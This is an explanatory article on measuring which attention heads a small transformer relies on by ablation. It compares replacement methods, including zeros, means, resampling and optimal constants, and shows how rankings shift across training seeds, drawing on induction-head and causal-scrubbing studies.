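# Finding the attention heads a small transformer relies on by ablation, and how the answer changes across training seeds

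## What is an attention head, and what does ablating one measure?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Training sets their weights, and nobody decides in advance which part of the network will do which job. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each part does by reverse-engineering the trained network. One of their basic tools is ablation, in which they disable one part, run the rest as before and measure how much worse the predictions become.

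Attention heads are the units of a transformer that carry information from one token position to another. A small transformer has so few of them that a researcher can ablate each in turn and rank them all by how much the model's performance drops. The ranking suggests which heads that trained model relies on. If the researcher trains the same model again from another random start, the top-ranked head often has a different number and is sometimes in a different layer.

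### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token in training. This gives one vector per position. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them before passing them to the next layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts each position's vector into one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

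Most transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues studied "attention-only" models, which have no MLP layers, and used at most two attention layers so that the models were simple enough to analyze in detail.

### What a head computes

An attention layer holds several heads that run in parallel. Write xⱼ for the residual-stream vector at position j. The head multiplies each xⱼ by a value matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results over positions, and multiplies that average by an output matrix W_O. Its output at position i is therefore

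h(x)ᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The full grid of these shares is the head's attention pattern, and a picture of the grid is an attention map.

The shares come from two more matrices. A query matrix W_Q turns the vector at position i into a query, and a key matrix W_K turns the vector at each position j into a key. Their dot product is the score for position j, which is large when the query and key point the same way. Softmax then converts the scores for position i and all earlier positions into positive shares that add up to one.

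In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine how much each position attends to each token, and the value and output matrices determine what an attended token adds at that position. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable, so if two positions attend equally to the same source token, that token adds the same vector at both, regardless of why they attend to it.

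Program code usually hides the fact that heads are independent. It stacks the results r¹, r², … of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies this by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and obtained

W_O · [r¹, r², …] = W_O¹ · r¹ + W_O² · r² + …

So the layer adds up its heads' outputs. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) had used the same sum for ablation, multiplying each term by a switch set to 1 or 0. Setting one switch to 0 deletes that head and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. This still affects later layers, which compute from the altered stream. The damage therefore includes what the head contributed directly to the prediction and whatever later heads could not do without it.

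Because the layer's output is a sum over its heads, the code must zero a head's output before the output matrix mixes it with the others. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's finished output. Every slice at that point contains contributions from all the heads, so the program was not removing any single head. Huang compared it with a correct version on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

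### Two heads that complete a repetition

Suppose the model has received the tokens "fern drum salt fern". If the sequence is repeating, the next token is "drum". Two heads in successive layers can produce that prediction.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. At position 2 ("drum") it attends to position 1 and adds a vector to the residual stream that amounts to "the token before this one was fern".
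2. In the second layer, an induction head forms a query at position 4, the second "fern". The query matches keys that contain "the token before this one was fern".
3. Position 2 has such a key, so nearly all of the head's attention goes there.
4. The head's value and output matrices copy the identity of the token at position 2 into the stream at position 4, which raises the score of "drum".

At the next position the same two heads find "salt", and so on through the repetition. The rule does not depend on the tokens involved. It needs two layers because a head on its own computes its attention scores from the two tokens it compares, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The head has no access to the token before the one it attends to unless a head in an earlier layer has copied that information to the attended position.

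This is the minimal version of the mechanism. A correction to the 2021 paper reports that two of the induction heads in its example model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of another route in GPT-2, where the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. Because a head's mechanism is much harder to read from the weights in large models with MLP layers, they define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, where it attends to the token after the earlier copy and raises that token's probability. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns against conflating this definition with the mechanistic one. A head that passes the behavioural test need not use the two-step mechanism, and it may do other things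 on ordinary text.

### The ablation effect

The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss, the average negative log-probability that it gives to the correct next token, in units called nats. The ablation effect of a head is a difference between two losses on the same inputs:

ablation effect = loss with the head's output replaced − loss of the intact model

The replacement may be zeros or something milder, such as an average, and this choice can change the ranking of the heads. A positive effect means the model does worse without the head. Effects can also be negative, as when Michel and colleagues found that removing some heads from a translation model improved its translations.

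One example is an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L1H3 is head 3 in the second layer. Each test input is a block of 50 different tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, followed by the same block again. The first block is unpredictable, so no model can average a loss much below 6.9 nats there (the natural logarithm of 1,000). From the second token of the repeated block onwards, a model with working induction can predict every token by copying from the first block, so the test averages the loss over those 49 predictions. Because the tokens are random, a head that merely copies plausible-looking words does not lower the loss.

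In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 0.40 nats on the repeated block, and replacing L1H3 raises the loss to 3.10 nats. The ablation effect of L1H3 is the difference, 2.70 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token drops by a factor of about fifteen, from 0.67 to 0.045. If no other head has a larger effect, L1H3 is this model's strongest head on this task.

Accuracy can be used instead of loss, but it is less sensitive. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones. No ablation can lower the arithmetic score any further. On the copying task, removing a head may sharply reduce the model's confidence while its first choice stays correct, in which case accuracy does not change. Ablation changed log-probability on both tasks.

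### Why an attention map is weaker evidence

An attention map shows which tokens a head attends to, but not how much information the head moves from them or whether later layers use it. Elhage and colleagues note that heads often attend to some default token when no token matches, and that the value vectors at these default tokens are small, so a head can attend strongly to a token while moving almost no information from it. The map can also hide a head's dependence on another head. In the "fern" example, the induction head's map shows strong attention to "drum" but not the previous-token head that caused it.

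*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two heads in the first layer of a transformer for tabular data. Their attention was almost equally concentrated, but only one of them had a large ablation effect.

The dispute over whether attention maps explain a model's predictions predates most work on language-model circuits. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) altered the attention weights of trained text models and found very different maps that gave nearly the same predictions. They concluded that one cannot say a model made a prediction because it attended to particular words. Their main results concern recurrent networks, an older design, and attention was more closely linked to other measures of importance in the non-recurrent models they tried. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed this test and proposed another,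 which uses a small diagnostic network to judge whether a set of attention weights is meaningful.

Ablation avoids much of this because it changes the model instead of observing it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain the difference using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has associations on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions on the second, and counterfactuals about a particular case on the top. Attention maps belong on the lowest rung and ablations on the second. An ablation can show that the intervention changes the model's behaviour on the inputs tested, but not that the ablated part is the only one responsible for that behaviour.

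### Necessary, sufficient, and for what

A large ablation effect is evidence that the head is necessary for the behaviour in this trained model on the inputs tested. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, similarly limit conclusions to the prompts tested for the wider family of methods that overwrite a network's internal values. A small effect is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the head, because ablating a head the model does use can have almost no effect if something else can substitute for it.

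*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In the "fern" example, both heads are necessary but neither is sufficient. The induction head has nothing to match without the previous-token head, and the previous-token head predicts nothing by itself.

Researchers often test sufficiency by patching. They run the model on a corrupted input, replace one component's output with its output from a clean run, and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda show how this can mislead, using a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head passes "Nobel" to a later neuron, which combines it with "Peace". Patching in the neuron's clean output is enough to restore "Prize" because that output already contains the head's contribution. Patching in only the head's clean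 output does not restore it, so patching would miss the head, while ablation-style tests detect both parts.

The ablation effect also doesn't identify what a head computes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined an apparently strong case. Removing five selected heads from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced performance by 1.875 nats on clock arithmetic questions and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt tokens undid 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then tested whether this head carries the instruction to add or subtract by moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control that moved no new operation, so the head was carrying something broader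 about the prompt. Huang is similarly careful about the five strongest heads in GPT-2 small. They matter for copying, but the evidence that they matter more for copying than for an unrelated task weakened when Huang repeated the test on a larger sample.

### The same model, trained again

A training seed is the number that sets a run's random initial weights, its random data order, or both. A head's identity is its address, such as L1H3. Its functional role is what it computes for the task, as defined by tests that don't depend on the address. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives one such test, on which any head in any layer can score well. The test uses a random block of T tokens that repeats, and scores each head by how strongly position i in the second block attends to position i − (T − 1), which is where an induction head should attend.

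Early work on induction heads had little reason to separate which head it was from what the head did. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, with one training run for each. More recent work has compared runs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) trained one 51-million-parameter model from six seeds and used a spectral statistic to pick out the heads that seemed to serve a given task. It picked four heads in layer 0 for one seed, and two in layer 6 and two in layer 7 for another. The statistic is not an ablation, and it can miss heads. In the second model, removing the same four layer-0 heads that were picked in the first model did as much damage as removing the four picked in the second. Still, no two of the six seeds gave the same set. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) likewise found that heads in GPT-like models varied much more between training runs than the residual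 stream did, and that heads in the middle layers were the least stable.

In the sixteen-head model the result might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Training seed | Loss of intact model | Strongest head | Its ablation effect | Effect of L1H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | L1H3 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0.42 | L1H6 | 2.55 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.39 | L0H2 | 2.81 | 0.06 |

The three models are about equally good at the task. Someone who studied only the first would call L1H3 essential, but it is close to useless in the other two. L1H6 may do exactly the same job in the second model as L1H3 does in the first, so that only the head's position differs. The third model is harder to interpret because its strongest head, L0H2, is in the first layer, where a two-layer model cannot form an ordinary induction head. L0H2 may be a previous-token head with a slightly larger ablation effect than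 an induction head in the second layer, or the model may complete the repetition in some other way. The effects in the table are compatible with all three possibilities.

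## What should replace the head that is removed?

Ablating a head means replacing its output in the layer's sum of head outputs, even if only with a vector of zeros. The choice of replacement changes the size of the ablation effects and sometimes changes which head has the largest effect. Researchers have used zeros, the head's average output, its output on a different input, and constants found by optimisation. One variant also freezes the attention weights of the other heads.

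The ablation effect is the average of L(x, c) − L(x, a(x)) over the test inputs, where a(x) is the head's output on input x and L(x, c) is the model's loss on x when c replaces that output.

### Zeros

c = 0

Zero ablation shows how the trained model behaves with the head switched off and nothing else adjusted. Engineers who want to shrink a model by deleting heads need this information. The method requires no reference data, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an analysis of how language models compensate for ablated parts, calls it the simplest option to implement.

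*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a comparison of reasoning models before and after their last stages of training, splits a head's output into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both. Removing μ can hurt the model's performance even though μ carries no information about the particular input, because training fitted the later weights with that constant present.

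### An average

c = μ = (1/N) · Σₙ a(xₙ)

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over N reference inputs. This removes δ(x) and keeps μ, so it measures how much the model relies on the output varying between inputs.

Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. If every prompt is Python code and a head writes "this is Python" each time, that signal is part of the average. Mean ablation leaves it in place, and the head may look useless. If half of the prompts are English prose, the signal varies between prompts, and removing that variation may hurt performance. A head may also write one thing early in the text and another late, and a single average over all positions mixes the two. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore recommends reference inputs that match the test inputs in token position and prompt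 structure.

An invented example shows how far zeros and means can disagree. A model outputs one number, which is the sum of what heads A and B write, and its loss is the squared difference from the intact model's output. Head A writes 5 plus variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. Head B writes variation with a standard deviation of 1 around zero. For a head with mean μ and standard deviation σ, replacing the output by a constant c costs on average

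σ² + (μ − c)²

Zeroing head A therefore raises the loss by 0.04 + 25 = 25.04, and zeroing head B raises it by 1. Mean ablation removes the second term, so the increase for A falls to 0.04 while the increase for B stays at 1. In the same model on the same inputs, head A is the strongest head under zero ablation and head B is the strongest under mean ablation, each by a factor of about 25. Both results are correct, because the model needs the 5 that head A supplies, but a constant could supply it, whereas no constant can replace head B.

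### The head's output on another input

c = a(x′), with x′ drawn independently of x

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output it produces on another, randomly chosen input. The head therefore writes a value it does produce, but for the wrong input. The researcher repeats this over many draws and averages the losses. *The Hydra Effect* points out that mean ablation averages the outputs first and measures one effect, while resample ablation measures the effect of each output and averages those effects. In the two-head example, resampling raises the loss by 0.08 for head A and 2 for head B. These figures are twice those for mean ablation because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

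A distinction from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains the extra damage. A replacement can hurt the model through deletion, which removes information about the input x that later layers need, or through spoofing, which inserts wrong information, so that the model treats x as some other input or reaches a combination of internal values that never occurred in training. For example, if an induction head completes "fern drum salt fern" with "drum", and its replacement comes from a prompt where the right answer was "lamp", the model loses the evidence for "drum" and also receives evidence for "lamp". Only the loss of the evidence for "drum" reflects the work the head was doing.

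One way to reduce spoofing is counterfactual ablation, which uses an x′ that resembles x in everything except the property under study. A common test case is the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should answer "John". The counterfactual prompt keeps the sentence but replaces the names with random others. For the repeated blocks of random tokens described earlier, a counterfactual input could keep the second block and put unrelated tokens in the first. However, somebody has to design such pairs for every task, and the replacement still depends on x, so it may leak useful information about x.

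### The constant that does the least damage

c = a*, where a* is the constant that minimises the average of L(x, c)

Li and Janson call this optimal ablation. It measures how well the rest of the model could do if this head gave it no information about the input. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed.

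The optimal constant a* never gives a larger ablation effect than zeros, the mean or independent resampling. Let g(c) be the average loss over the test inputs when the constant c replaces the head's output. By definition, a* minimizes g.

1. Zero and the mean are both constants, so g(a*) ≤ g(0) and g(a*) ≤ g(μ).
2. Resampling picks c at random without regard to x. Once it has picked a particular c, the expected loss over the inputs is g(c). The overall expected loss is therefore an average of values of g, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum.
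3. The intact model's loss is the same in all these cases, so subtracting it leaves the order unchanged.

The proof requires the same loss and the same inputs throughout. If the mean has a separate value for each position, the optimal constant must too. Gradient descent finds only an approximate minimum, and a constant fitted to one sample of inputs can do slightly worse than the mean on another. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation because its replacement depends on x.

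In the two-head example, the mean is the best constant because σ² + (μ − c)² is smallest at c = μ. Real models have nonlinear steps after the head, so the mean and the best constant usually differ. Li and Janson measured the effects of ablating attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, the effect of using the optimal constant was 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resampling effect and 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect. They attribute all of the additional effect of the other replacements to spoofing, because the optimal constant gives the model no more information about x than those replacements do.

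The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with the counterfactual ranking was 0.590 for zeros, 0.825 for means, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal constants. This favours optimal ablation if the counterfactual ranking is a good standard, which Li and Janson argue but cannot prove. The smaller effects found with optimal ablation are not evidence for it by themselves, because the method produces smaller effects by construction.

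Li and Janson's more independent evidence comes from circuits, small sets of connections that are supposed to perform a task by themselves. Researchers had worked out circuits by hand for the indirect object task and a year-comparison task. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside the circuit with optimal constants, the best automatically found circuits of the same size had losses 29% and 42% below those of the handmade ones. Under the other ablation methods, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections than the handmade ones and losses 70 to 85% lower. Either the handmade circuits were far from the best possible, or the older methods inflated their losses through spoofing by the ablated parts. Li and Janson favour the second explanation.

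Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. If a head normally sends strong, exact information, there may be no neutral value for it, and even the best constant will somewhat distort what the later layers compute. The search may also find a constant that switches on a mechanism the intact model never used for the task, making the head look less important than it is. Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity.

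Li and Janson measure the loss by comparing the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model, so the effect cannot be negative. If the loss is instead measured against the correct next token, as in the ablation effect defined earlier, a well-chosen constant can improve on the intact model, making the effect negative. The proof holds for both losses.

### Freezing the attention weights

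Ablating a head changes the residual stream, and later heads then compute new attention weights from the altered stream. Pattern-preserving ablation prevents this. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe the procedure. The first run leaves the model intact and records every head's attention weights. The second run sets the chosen head's output to zero and makes the other heads use the recorded weights. In the notation of the earlier formula, another head's output becomes

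W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · x̃ⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ comes from the first run and x̃ⱼ is the altered stream vector in the second. The ablation can therefore change what later heads copy, but it can't change where they attend. Full ablation is their name for the ordinary version, in which later heads compute their attention afresh.

The two methods give very different results for a pair of heads like those in the "fern" example. Fully ablating the previous-token head removes the key the induction head was matching, so the induction head stops attending to "drum". Under pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head still attends to "drum" and copies it, so the previous-token head has an effect near zero in the minimal version of the mechanism. For the induction head in the last layer, the two methods give exactly the same result because there is no later attention to freeze. If the strongest head in a two-layer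 model under full ablation is a previous-token head with a slightly larger effect than an induction head, the model will therefore have a different strongest head once the attention weights are frozen.

Whether to freeze is a separate choice from which replacement vector to use. Aoyama and Wilcox combined freezing with zeros, but it can also be combined with a mean.

### How much the choice matters in practice

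An independent researcher reported a stark disagreement in a forum post about Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. The researcher ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured the change in a feature's activity rather than in the model's loss. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break residual-stream vectors into a small number of active features, and it responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The test inputs were 2,000 sequences, each with a random prefix, a pair of tokens A B, a short gap and then A again.

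| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| L12H3 | −57% | +7% |
| L12H6 | −12% | +1% |
| L12H0 | −19% | +4% |
| L12H2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, L12H3 appears to drive the feature, and the researcher had half drafted a write-up saying so before trying mean ablation. Under mean ablation, none of these four heads reduced the feature, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% in either direction. The two methods sometimes agree, since ablating L12H6 reduced a different feature, related to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both.

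The author notes that the work covers only one model and one layer. The general pattern held for three training seeds of the autoencoder, but the effect sizes come from one run and need replication. The author did not run resample ablation. The mean-ablation result might mean that many heads each contribute a little, or that backup heads compensate for whichever one is missing. The author also saw no principled reason to prefer the zero-ablation answer to the mean-ablation one.

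Mean ablation may also have hidden a contribution from L12H3 to the feature. Every test input contained a repetition, and the average came from those same inputs, so mean ablation kept anything L12H3 wrote on all of them. The feature may depend partly on that constant signal. Replacing the head's output with its average over inputs without repetitions would test this.

Aoyama and Wilcox, by contrast, report that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results, though they give no figures for the comparison. They ablated heads one at a time in small GPT-2-style models and in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, and measured how well the models' word probabilities predicted human reading times. Their result does little to settle the Gemma disagreement, because both of their methods replace the head with zeros. The two methods could also still disagree on repeated random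 tokens, where the previous-token head matters mainly through the attention of a later head.

Experiments that ablated several heads together provide more relevant evidence. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6 when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with means, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 5.9 across four samples of the data. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by only about 6. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed between 1 and 20% of the heads at a time in twelve language models. They found that heads carrying a summary of the task demonstrated in the prompt mattered more for learning from examples than induction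 heads did. This held under mean ablation, zero ablation and a third method that replaces a head's output with that of another, randomly chosen head.

These results show that the effect of ablating a preselected group of heads can remain large when the ablation method changes. They are weaker evidence about the ranking of single heads. The Llama comparison applied both methods to the same five heads, so it could not show whether selecting heads by mean ablation would have produced a different five.

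Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zeros, means, resampling and their own method, peak ablation, in language and vision models, and found that the best choice varied with the model and the setting. *Thinking Sparks!* gives a practical reason for using zeros despite the objections to them. In a pilot on competition mathematics, mean ablation of five heads linked to reasoning lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of five heads from the base model. The prompts varied so much in length and content that a faithful average was hard to construct, so the main experiments used zeros. The paper claims only that a large effect under zero ablation shows that the heads are necessary under complete removal. But the similar drops in the pilot may mean that the two groups mattered about equally, in which case a method that separates them more sharply is not necessarily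 more accurate.

### The objection from unfamiliar internal states

The usual argument against zero ablation is that later layers were trained on residual-stream vectors that always included output from every head. Removing one head's output may put the vector outside the range those layers can handle, which would raise the loss for reasons unrelated to the head's information. For example, a large constant output, such as head A's 5, may keep a later unit above its threshold. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, so removing a large constant changes the scale of everything else the next layer receives.

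*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that zeroing any one first-layer head in a fully trained model with four layers of four heads raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. It cautions that zeros give later layers inputs outside the training distribution and that mean replacement would be more faithful. Yin and Steinhardt chose mean ablation for the same reason.

The mean can be just as unlike the head's real outputs, though. Suppose a head writes +3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half. Its mean is 0, which it never writes. An induction head has a similar problem in many dimensions. It copies one token at a time, but its mean output is a blend of hundreds of tokens that no single input produces. Resampling avoids this because each replacement is an output the head produced on some input. But it combines that output with a residual stream computed from a different input, and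 the later layers may not normally receive that combination.

Li and Janson take the reply further. A network's internal values all come from the same input, so they almost fully determine one another, and nearly any change to one of them alone creates a combination that could not have arisen naturally. On this view, it makes little sense to require an ablation to stay within the training distribution. It is more useful to ask whether the replacement gives the later layers wrong information about the input. A natural value can still do this if it corresponds to a different input, while an unnatural value does no harm if it affects those layers as the original would.

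*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes a related distinction between harmless and "pernicious" divergence. It finds that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal values away from those that occur naturally, and that whether this matters depends on how the network responds to the shifted values. Harmless and pernicious divergence are hard to tell apart in practice because the right answer is seldom known. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. This creates known cases of pernicious interventions for scoring detection methods.

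On the repeated-block task, guessing evenly among all the tokens gives a loss of 6.9 nats. If ablating a head pushes the loss well above that, the model must be concentrating probability on wrong tokens, which missing information alone cannot explain.

A researcher who trains the models could also switch off random heads during training, a form of dropout, so that later layers learn to treat a zero as an absent head. Li and Janson warn that this changes the model being studied, because training then favors spreading each job over several heads. Zero ablation would measure each head's effect more accurately, but in a different and probably less modular model.

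### What to fix before comparing seeds

The choice of replacement matters more when the comparison is between training runs. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a constant can sit in one head or another without changing the sum. Take the invented two-head model again and move the 5 from head A to head B:

| Model | Head | Mean output | Standard deviation | Effect with zeros | Effect with mean |
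|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 0.2 | 25.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 1 | 26.00 | 1.00 |

The two models give the same output on every input, yet the strongest head under zero ablation is A in the first and B in the second. Under mean ablation, it is B in both. Real training runs differ in much more than where a constant is placed, but the example shows that the strongest head under zero ablation can change even when the same head does the input-dependent computation.

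A researcher comparing seeds should therefore decide in advance whether to average each position separately or all together, which positions to overwrite, and whether later heads may recompute their attention. Every model should get the same test inputs and loss, the same pairs of inputs for resampling, and the same separate set of reference inputs for mean or optimal ablation. With optimal constants, every head should also get the same amount of optimisation, because a badly fitted constant may make a head look more important than it is.

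The researcher has to compute the replacement vectors separately for each model, using the same procedure, because each training run develops its own way of representing information in the residual stream. The mean output of L1H3 in one model is therefore an arbitrary vector in another.

With only sixteen heads, running both zero and mean ablation on every model takes little compute. If the two methods agree on the strongest head in each model, a difference between seeds probably doesn't come from the choice between them, although it could still come from sampling error. If they disagree in even one model, the strongest head there depends on the method, and the comparison between seeds has to be reported separately for each method.

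## What has ablation found in small transformers?

Systematic head-by-head ablation dates from 2019, when Michel and colleagues zero-ablated the heads of two trained models one at a time. One was a translation model with six layers of sixteen heads. Intact, it scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, only eight changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU points.

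They then removed every head in a layer except the best one. Most layers of the translation model worked with a single head, but doing this in the last layer that connects the translation to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. The other model was BERT, which has twelve layers of twelve heads. They had tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping only the best head in any one layer did not significantly reduce BERT's accuracy.

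Michel and colleagues also repeated the single-head ablations on text from a different domain. They found that the effects on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5 in both models, and concluded that the most important heads were "universally" important. They tested the same weights on different inputs, but did not retrain either model to see whether the same heads would again be the most important.

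### Induction heads in small language models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads in language models small enough for researchers to work out much of what the heads do. Their attention-only models had one to six layers, with twelve heads per layer, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens of web pages, books and code. A parallel set of models also had MLP layers. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations at many points during training.

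They asked which heads produce in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer, and then stayed there.

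Removing induction heads greatly reduced the gain. In the attention-only models, almost all of the gain appeared to come from these heads, from the time they formed until the end of training.

Removing most of the other heads increased the gain, but this doesn't mean those heads were harmful. In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 4.0 on the 50th token and 3.6 on the 500th, a gain of 0.4. Removing a head that predicts common word pairs raises the losses to 4.4 and 3.8. The gain rises to 0.6, although the model is worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of the language or the context, so the context can contribute more when a head that supplies the general knowledge is missing. Ranking heads by their effect on this gain can therefore give a different order from ranking them by their effect on ordinary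 loss.

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, and considered the one from ablation by far the strongest for the models it covered. Some of the other arguments are correlational. For example, induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves, but a third change could have caused both.

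Ablation is especially easy to interpret in an attention-only model. Apart from a final rescaling, the model's output scores are a sum of terms from the heads and one term that depends only on the current token. Any gain from earlier text therefore has to come from the heads. If the other heads' attention patterns are frozen, removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that contain it. Olsson and colleagues rely on this freezing to justify treating the result as the head's contribution.

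Freezing attention during ablation hides what a previous-token head does for a later head. Previous-token heads could therefore be just as necessary as induction heads, even though induction heads were found to supply nearly all of the gain.

For small models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads supply most of the gain as medium instead of strong. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP neuron even if the head had no meaningful role, and an MLP layer that draws on two heads may work reasonably well with only one of them. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, because both the number of heads and the computation each test requires grow with model size.

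Some of the small models didn't fit the general pattern:

- The six-layer attention-only model had a head that was not an induction head, yet ablating it changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the early jump in in-context learning.
- The six-layer model with MLPs had one induction head whose removal had the opposite effect on the gain from the others.
- In the four-layer model with MLPs, the ablation effects were much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model.

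Olsson and colleagues list these oddities as unexplained. They trained each model only once, so they could not tell whether each oddity came from the model's depth or from that particular training run.

The behavioural test on repeated random tokens, not the ablations, identified the induction heads. In the attention-only models, the heads that passed it were in the last layer. In models with MLPs and five or six layers, they were more often in the second-to-last layer. The weights of the small attention-only models gave evidence about the mechanism, since heads with the induction attention pattern also tended to have query and key matrices suited to matching the current token against the output of a previous-token head.

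### How much the two-step account explains

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used two-layer attention-only models to test the simple two-step account of induction from the "fern" example. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Redwood's Adam Scherlis reports that previous-token heads reliably appeared in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each.

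Redwood then replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the damage from ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token avoided 99%. For the induction head, attending only to the first token of the text and tokens that followed an exact match avoided about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row avoided another 10%.

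Later in 2022, Redwood researchers applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing to a model with two attention-only layers of eight heads each, the same shape as the sixteen-head example. They used attention maps to pick out L0H0 as the previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads. They measured the loss on ordinary web text, but only after tokens where copying from earlier text tends to help. Resample-ablating both induction heads together raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213.

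Causal scrubbing applies resample ablation to the separate pathways into a head. The researcher keeps the pathways that an explanation calls important and feeds the others from a different text. If the explanation is complete, the loss should stay near that of the intact model. The Redwood team reported how much of the 0.053 each version of the explanation recovered:

| What the induction heads may use | Share of the 0.053 recovered |
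|---|---|
| Only the attended token itself for the values | 90% |
| Only the previous-token head's record of the previous token for the keys | 79% |
| Only the current token itself for the queries | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

The simple account recovered only about a third of what the induction heads contributed. Its weakest part was its description of their queries. Three first-layer heads attended partly or mainly to copies of the current token, and their output helped form these queries. The induction heads also used more than one preceding token to find a match.

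The researchers then allowed more pathways. Recovery rose to 62% when they included the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens, and to 76% when they let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens. It reached 91% when they left the previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies of the same token intact in the queries and keys, but that version explains little about what those heads do. A more specific version recovered 89%.

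The original ablation showed only that the two induction heads together mattered on the selected tokens. It did not rank them, and the heads' labels came from attention maps. The scrubbing experiments tested how the heads work, but only in one trained model. They also suggest that a strong first-layer head, such as L0H2 in the invented table of three seeds, may not be a previous-token head, because other first-layer heads can help an induction head by shaping its queries.

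### Several heads for one job

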